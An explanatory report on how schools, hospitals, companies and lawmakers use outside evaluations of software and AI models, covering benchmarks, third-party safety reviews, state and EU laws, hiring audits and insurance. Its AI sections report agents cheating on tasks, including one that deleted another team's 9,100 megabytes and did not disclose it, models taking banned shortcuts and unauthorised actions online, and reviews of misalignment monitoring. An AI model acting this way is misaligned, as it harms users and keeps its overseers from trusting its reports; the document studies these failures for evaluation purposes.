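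States found it easier to limit screen time. Whiteboard Advisors' *Screen Time Legislation Is Moving Fast* (2026) counts six states that passed screen-time laws by mid-May. The laws range from a study in Maine to a near-total ban for kindergarten through third grade in Utah. Iowa caps digital instruction at 60 minutes a day in kindergarten through fifth grade. Over a 180-day school year, that allows 180 hours, about six times what first graders averaged on the reading software in the federal study. The cap is unlikely to make schools drop any single product, and it gives a well-tested program no advantage over an untested one.

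Large districts have also restricted AI without waiting for trials. THE Journal reports that Los Angeles ended a policy that let pupils aged 13 and over use generative AI under supervision, and that New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for pupils.

### Contracts that pay for results

An outcomes-based contract makes part of a vendor's payment depend on how pupils do. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting helps districts write such agreements. Its director, Brittany Miller, told Apfel that buyers need to make vendors help schools use products properly, or the past 20 years of badly used products will repeat themselves. A vendor that loses money when pupils don't log in has a reason to provide that help. These contracts also address buyers' doubts that results from elsewhere apply to them, because payment depends on how their own pupils do.

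Deciding what to pay for is difficult because a district that pays for every pupil who reaches a target also pays for those who would have reached it without the software. Suppose the district pays $100 per pupil, and half of its pupils would have reached the target anyway. If the software raises scores by 0.10 SD, 54 pupils in every 100 will reach the target, so the district pays $5,400 for four extra pupils reaching it, or $1,350 each. If the software has no effect, the district still pays $5,000.

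As with a pilot, the remedy is a comparison group, but a small district would need to share the contract with others to have enough classes for one. No published study appears to show whether these contracts raise pupils' scores or lead districts to buy better products.

### When outside judgments counted

Outside judgments seem to have influenced buyers most when there were few options, the rating was simple, the buyer was already due to choose, and money or permission depended on the result. Ohio's reading list met all four conditions. Nobody has tested the conditions separately in schools, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

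The best-supported condition for evidence to matter, at least to vendors, is that money or permission depends on it. Zaner-Bloser appealed when Ohio left out its program, and publishers added phonics when states required it. But overstuffed textbooks show that companies may do only what a rule literally requires. Federal money was also tied to evidence tiers, but nobody has shown that the tiers changed what schools bought, perhaps because the strict requirements cover so little spending.

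The evidence on timing comes mainly from outside schools. In the trials that DellaVigna and colleagues followed up, American cities were far more likely to adopt a message if they were already sending something similar. The small association LaVenia found is at least consistent with timing mattering in schools. Districts often wait about six years to replace a curriculum, so only about a sixth of them choose a new one in any year. If a good review added one percentage point to a product's share of all classrooms each year, about 6 percent of the districts choosing that year would have to pick the product because of the review.

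The effect of a simple rating is harder to separate from the effect of a short list of options. EdReports' colours are easier to quote at a board meeting than the clearinghouse's six ratings and its label for the amount of evidence. But EdReports also covers nearly every core course, which is possible because that market is small. A district looking for practice software faces thousands of tools, most of them unrated, and a simpler label would not change that.

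The ratings that mattered in these cases mostly described a product's contents, because trials of particular curricula were scarce. The immediate reason Ohio reconsidered Superkids was the publisher's appeal, although studies showing gains already existed.

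## How buyers and deployers use outside AI evaluations

Districts could ignore most trials of classroom software because little depended on them. Most organisations that use AI systems (deployers) are also free to ignore outside evaluations, though some now have legal duties. Many deployers buy their AI. A hospital, for example, may get a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate from the company that runs its medical records. Other deployers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the models they use and also sell them to others. A developer often knows about an outside evaluation because it invited the evaluator, but a buyer has to come across it.

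### What outside evaluators test

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming ability, has 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. For each problem, the model gets a description and the code from before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. Anyone who can use a model can run the benchmark on it without special access, and whoever runs it pays for it. This is often the developer, which announces the score when it releases the model.

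A benchmark gives every model the same test, so it is much faster than a school trial and needs no control group. But it measures what the model can do alone, not how much more a company's programmers get done once they have it.

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It is a public collection of tests that compare how often AI models misbehave, or how easily people can make them do so, and it has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan writes the tests and runs them on each new release. The company gains if buyers worry about AI misbehaving, much as Instructure gains if districts worry about evidence, but its rankings are still useful to a buyer who has no others.

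One of the benchmarks measures how often AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, cheat to finish ordinary work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. In one run, an agent was asked to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it.

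| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The large gaps in this table mean more than the small ones. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, so a single scenario could account for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not for the difference between either of them and Grok 4.7. The three Google models also differ so much that a buyer can infer little about one from a good experience with another, which is a problem for anyone who buys on a colleague's recommendation.

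The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, also runs such tests. It tested the hacking ability of five leading models, and all five took banned shortcuts without being prompted to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute used another AI model to look for rule-breaking in the records of each run, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because that monitor may miss some cases. A buyer who saw only that headline would think the models much alike, even though Gray Swan's table gives the impression that some hardly ever cheat. The two evaluations used different tasks, and it may be that neither set resembles the buyer's own.

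### Reviews of a developer's own claims

Some evaluators examine a developer's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic publishes risk reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and METR, a donor-supported nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviews parts of these reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the claim that misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026.

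They thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's evidence, like a null result from an imprecise trial, might therefore have looked much the same if the risk had been higher.

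Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

Anthropic was already changing these terms. Five days before the review, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and desks. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

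An evaluator can get more access while the public sees less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal data to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers could follow most of the reasoning in the lightweight October review but had to take much more on trust in the far better informed November one.

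That makes METR's independence more important, but not everyone is convinced of it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

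The last point is the strongest, because METR has no power of its own to demand access. The worry about social ties is also fair, but METR's published judgements have not been especially friendly. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that there was very little risk from its models automating research.

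None of this helps a hospital or a school decide which product to buy. METR assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and a customer choosing between two chatbots bears almost none of that risk. The same is true of the risk in Gray Swan's tests of whether people can trick a model into helping with chemical weapons. Its cheating test should interest buyers more, since the deleted files could have been theirs.

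### How a benchmark goes out of date

Trial results for classroom software often applied to versions that had since changed. AI products change even faster, and tests of them can also become less useful over time.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. To build it, OpenAI had three experienced programmers judge each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500 that seemed fair. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the company would stop reporting scores on it.

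Part of the trouble was that the scoring rejected correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Those 82 made up about 16 percent of the benchmark. For one problem, the hidden tests called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a model could fix the bug and still fail. With those problems in the benchmark, a model that had never seen the answers would have had trouble scoring far above 84 percent, and the best score had already reached 80.9 percent.

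Models had also seen some of the answers. The problems come from public code, which AI developers train on, and every model OpenAI checked could recite details of some problems or their original solutions. OpenAI first suspected this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems it considered nearly impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, so leaked answers could produce a rise of that size without any improvement in programming.

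OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would switch its public dashboard to the new test. In eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, it estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

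Some of the broken tasks rejected correct work, and others accepted incomplete work. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether it passed those tasks through skill, lax marking or having seen the answers.

An outdated benchmark is more misleading than an old trial of a reading program. The trial is still accurate about the version it tested, but people can keep using the benchmark to produce scores for new models. The research group Epoch AI still keeps its page on the older benchmark SWE-bench Verified, now labeled "Flawed", but a buyer who finds a score from that benchmark in a sales presentation will not see the label.

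Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders therefore cannot audit them as OpenAI audited the coding problems, where many faults had survived three expert reviews. Buyers must choose between tests that anyone can check and tests that are less likely to leak.

### What hospitals check

The best official data on AI buyers cover hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey for the US government's health technology office. In 2024, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records, for example to estimate the chance that a patient would get worse or miss an appointment. The survey asked those hospitals whether they had checked their models for accuracy and for bias (whether a model works worse for some groups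 of patients). In 2024 it also asked whether they had checked performance after installation.

| Check | How many models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All or most | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy | Some or few | 17% | 11% |
| Bias | All or most | 44% | 57% |
| Bias | Some or few | 29% | 17% |
| After installation | All or most | Not asked | 58% |
| After installation | Some or few | Not asked | 20% |

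Adding the rows gives higher totals for 2024, with 82 percent of hospitals reporting checks for accuracy and 74 percent for bias. Few of the remaining hospitals said they had checked nothing. Most did not know, and they made up 15 percent of all respondents on accuracy and 21 percent on bias. The respondent was usually the chief information officer, so in those hospitals the person in charge of the software generally did not know whether anyone had checked.

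Press reports often give lower numbers. Healthcare Dive, citing a *Health Affairs* study that used the 2023 survey, reported that 61 percent of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested them for bias. Those figures are close to the shares of hospitals that checked all or most of their models that year, so the study probably used that stricter count.

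These rates are high compared with those for school districts, whose pilots seldom measured effectiveness. Part of the reason may be that hospitals have an easier question to answer. Staff can check whether a model predicts sepsis by comparing its past warnings with records of which patients later developed sepsis, without a comparison group or a year-long wait. This check measures the accuracy of the warnings, but finding out whether patients do better when doctors receive them takes a trial.

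Hospitals reported on their own diligence, so they may have overstated it, and only 51 percent responded to the survey in 2024. The survey also didn't cover what hospitals did after testing a model, so one that found a model poor and kept it would count as a success.

Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test predictive AI models locally, as were those that belonged to larger groups or built their own models, according to Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals predicting risks for inpatients checked more often than those using AI for outpatient follow-up. The hospitals least able to run their own tests would gain the most from outside evaluations, as would small school districts.

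Hospitals also get most of these products without a separate purchase. In 2024, 80 percent of the hospitals that used predictive AI had at least one model from the company that supplied their records system. Among customers of the largest records company, 90 percent used predictive AI, compared with 50 percent of hospitals with other suppliers. Those customers tend to be bigger, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, a hospital that can turn on a model in software it already owns may never hold a meeting where someone would ask for an outside study.

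### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known outside test of a hospital product examined a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, included the model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals used it before independent researchers had published a large test of it.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* how well Epic's sepsis prediction model had performed over 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Random scores would do so 50 percent of the time. Epic had reported a figure of 76 to 83 percent in its own documents, but the researchers found 63 percent.

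Epic's sepsis model would raise an alarm in about 180 of every 1,000 hospital stays. About 22 of those patients would have sepsis, and the model would miss about 44 others who had it. Epic objected that hospitals were meant to tune the model to their own patients before relying on it.

In October 2022 the health news organisation STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed the data the model used and its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own records before using it. The timing and content of the changes suggest that the criticism had an effect, though Epic may have already planned some of them. So the study probably affected hospitals through Epic's update. Nobody seems to have counted how many hospitals turned off the old version because of the study.

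Michigan's hospital had already stopped its alerts once, in April 2020, before the study came out. Doctors later explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms. The hospital did not need a published study to learn of the problem, because its own staff were receiving the alarms. The case also shows that a sound local check can become outdated when the patients change, even if the software stays the same.

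### Companies that buy AI

There is much less good evidence on other buyers. Consultancies and vendors often survey companies about AI, but they have services to sell, and few official surveys are as large as the hospital one. For schools, the closest figures are CoSN's on what districts require of vendors. Districts generally showed more interest in a product's safety than in proof that it works.

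According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), most public data on the safety of AI models comes from developers' own tests, and Gray Swan hopes that independent results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* will help businesses weigh the risk of using a particular model. The tracker had been public for only four days by 5 December, too short a time for any effect on contracts or market share to show.

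Many companies can try AI models on their own work instead of reading outside tests. They can often do this in days and pay only for what they use. These trials may be better evidence of everyday quality than any benchmark.

A company's own small trial can easily miss rare failures. If an agent cheats at the 4.1 percent rate Gray Swan found for Claude Fable 5.2, the company has a 43 percent chance of seeing no cheating in 20 trial tasks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent, it has a 45 percent chance of seeing none even in 100 tasks. It would notice Grok 4.7's cheating quickly. Outside testing is therefore most useful for rare but serious failures, provided the tester's scenarios resemble the company's work. An agent's cheating rate at the company could be much lower than Gray Swan's figure if the company's tasks offer fewer chances to cheat.

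### When developers act on findings

A developer can act on a finding without persuading a purchasing committee. The biggest such decision in 2026 began with a developer's own assessment, not an outside evaluation. In April, Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its assessment showed a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the delay among the decisions that hurt the company but favoured safety. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions hurt the company considerably, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

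Outsiders reviewed the model only after the restriction was in place. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. As with the University of Maryland's AI tutor, the institution that ran the test also controlled the release, so the episode is weak evidence that third parties can hold back a product.

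Outside findings have more plausibly changed how developers work. On 4 August the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without its usual safeguards. Five days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own, in which models got into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, described changes the company had made over the previous month. It blamed both the company's operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Because Anthropic's own findings and the institute's came out in the same week, there is no way to tell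 how much the outside report contributed to those changes.

The METR review that found Anthropic's argument inadequate seems to have had a more traceable effect, though only on a document. METR (2026) published the original review in May alongside an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report as the update anticipated. An evaluator who can discuss a draft with the company has an advantage over a researcher who posts the results of a school trial online and hopes a superintendent will read them.

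Reviews can also arrive too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have passed the level of ability Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR published the review on 5 November, more than three months after 15 July and four days before Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2.

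## Laws and contracts that require AI evaluation

Legislators can give an evaluation legal force by making a developer publish how it tests its models, making it hire an outside auditor, or letting officials stop a model that tests badly. California and New York require publication, and Illinois requires both publication and an audit. None of the three states lets officials stop a release because of a test result, but the European Union has a power of that sort.

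### Publishing a framework

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of their wording is identical. Both cover developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the RAISE Act's final text, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping to make a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime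 without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not cover a tutor that teaches badly or a sepsis alarm that misses most cases.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently report that none did, much as an edtech product can reach the lowest federal evidence tier before anyone has measured its effect. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes the kind of information it removed and explains why.

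Neither law sets a standard that models must meet, so a bad result has legal consequences only if the developer breaks its own promises. Suppose a company's framework commits it to holding back any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until certain safeguards are ready. If the company releases such a model without them, the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking its framework. But the company could weaken that commitment after a bad result, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

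The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer that only just counts as large. Both states can also fine developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives them a reason to describe their test results accurately.

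New York has one provision that resembles a power to block models, but it doesn't depend on how they perform. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, on Public.Law, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees the company owes.

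The regulator will know more than the public. Large developers must send it a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the regulator within 72 hours. The regulator will publish an annual report from 2028, but it will anonymise and combine the incidents, so a buyer may not be able to tell which company's model was involved.

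Both states considered stronger rules. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the California State Assembly's analysis of its replacement, SB 53, called the new bill "very light-touch". An earlier version of SB 53 required annual independent audits, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the final law does not. New York's governor signed a version of that state's law in December 2025 that barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. She and the legislature had already agreed to amend it, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. The amended law, signed in March 2026, dropped the ban. Legislators in Vermont and Utah similarly removed the toughest parts of their school software bills before passing them.

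### The Illinois audit

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes duties much like those in California and New York. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also hire an independent third party each year to audit whether they comply with their frameworks.

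According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive them. The fines are the same as New York's. A developer therefore cannot keep an audit private, as an edtech vendor can with a disappointing study.

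The audit tests compliance, which is narrower than safety. If a framework promises three tests of hacking ability, an auditor can check that the company ran all three without judging whether they would catch a dangerous model. METR mainly criticized the quality of the argument in Anthropic's risk report, because the evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment. A company whose report had the same weakness could still pass an Illinois audit. The developer also chooses the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

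It is unclear whether any of this will reach buyers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says it is not yet known how public audit reports will affect companies that build tools with the audited models, or those companies' customers. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* predicts that New York's law will affect most businesses through checks on their vendors. A bank, for instance, could add the audit summary to the documents it requires from an AI supplier. Because the audit covers a company's procedures instead of one model, it should go out of date more slowly than a benchmark score.

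The federal government could override the state laws before the audits begin. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for requiring audits of the leading developers twice a year, twice as often as Illinois does. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

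### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies that offer such models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that accept the safety chapter agree to let qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. They send a full report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

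The European Commission can also order its own evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit, which applies to companies with turnover up to €500 million, is roughly 15 times California's maximum for one violation. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion.

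A company does not need a licence from the Commission to release a model, so officials have to act afterwards, when customers may already depend on it. The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026, so there is little record of how readily it will act.

| Rule | Who is covered | Outside check | What becomes public | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Not required, but the developer reports any outside involvement | Framework and a risk summary for each model | A fine if the developer breaks its own framework |
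| RAISE Act, New York | Same | Same | Same | Same, with higher fines for repeat violations |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same revenue threshold | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Also an audit summary and redacted report | Fines for non-compliance |
| EU AI Act and code | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Outside testing for signatories, with exceptions; the Commission can order its own | Summaries where needed | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, and large fines |

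### The Amodei proposal

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving the US government the power to block AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI improving itself, and control of the industry's pace.

Under rules proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, government agencies or outside organisations they license would test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's commercial release, or even its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow a "well-defined administrative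 process", to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Amodei argues that a law is necessary because one company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everybody.

The essay went further than a draft bill Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could have acted only on a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department, and the companies they assessed could have paid them as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. They would have had 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*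 (2026) says courts could have halted a model for 45 days.

If an evaluator finds that a company's tests are too weak to rule out a disaster, that is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a disaster is close. Because the October draft used the word "imminent," such a finding would probably not have been enough to stop a release. Under the wording in the November essay, it might be, depending on how Congress defined an unacceptable risk.

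Safety advocates criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. This could happen because the draft would also have overridden some state laws, and a narrow federal power could replace broader state powers. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

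David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made the opposite complaint about the November plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. He argued that testing and assessment are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a maker of many small custom models cannot.

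The arithmetic behind this is sound. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 25 percent from one with $20 million. But a revenue threshold largely solves the problem, and all three state laws have one, as did Anthropic's October draft. The charge would be much stronger against a law that covered small developers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones people can download and alter, so there would be pressure to cover them.

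A threshold does not remove the broader worry about companies writing their own rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The October draft partly supports that worry because it would have let companies pay their evaluators and would have set a high bar for government action. An independent licensing body, with company fees paid into a common fund, would be harder for any one company to influence.

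So far the AI industry's commitments are voluntary, including an accord that the leading companies signed at the White House in September. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, said the administration would veto whatever the Democrats passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate with them.

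### What federal agencies must check before using AI

The federal government can require evaluation of the AI it buys. Its main rules come from White House budget office memoranda. M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output is a main basis for deciding who receives a benefit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment.

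If a high-impact system does not meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it. This is a stronger consequence than anything in the three state laws, although the product stays on the market for other customers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example because it would increase risk overall or seriously impede the agency's work. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and a yearly list of the ways they use AI.

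A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring a product after they buy it. Continued testing suits fast-changing AI products better than a single test before purchase.

In December 2025 the budget office added M-26-04, which applies to large language models. Vendors must agree to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and an agency can end a contract over a breach. Agencies are to ask for documents such as the developer's published description of a model, and may ask for the model's evaluation results. None of the three memoranda makes outside testing a general condition of sale, so a vendor can still win a contract on its own evidence and the agency's checks.

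### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, so it has a longer record than the rules for frontier models. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

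The main calculation is an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups by sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women to the next stage, the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though the published ratio might help a rejected candidate sue under other laws. An employer that fails to commission or publish an audit can be fined $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

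Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent). Some of the others may not have used such software. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is breaking the law or is exempt.

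The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits local governments, reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. About three quarters of test calls raising a problem with such tools did not reach the right place.

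No published study appears to show whether the audits changed which tools employers used. An employer with a poor ratio might drop the tool, ask the vendor to fix it, or decide that the law did not apply. In each case the employer might publish no audit. Published ratios may therefore be better than those of hiring tools in general.

Illinois's audits should be easier to enforce than New York City's. Few developers have enough revenue and computing power to be covered by the law, and all of them must register with the state, so officials will notice a missing report. New York City had to oversee thousands of employers and could not see their software.

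### Insurers, certificates and contracts

Private companies can also require evaluations. An insurer has a stronger reason to care about the result than most referees do, because it pays if the product fails. Suppose an AI agent has a 4 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The insurer needs to charge at least $40,000 a year to cover the expected loss. If a credible test showed that the chance was 0.8 percent, that minimum would fall to $8,000. Customers would see the test's effect in the price even if they never read the test.

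The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Armilla, a start-up whose policies Lloyd's of London insurers back, assesses a model before covering it and can pay out if its performance later drops. For example, a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, that combines an outside audit and technical tests with access to insurance.

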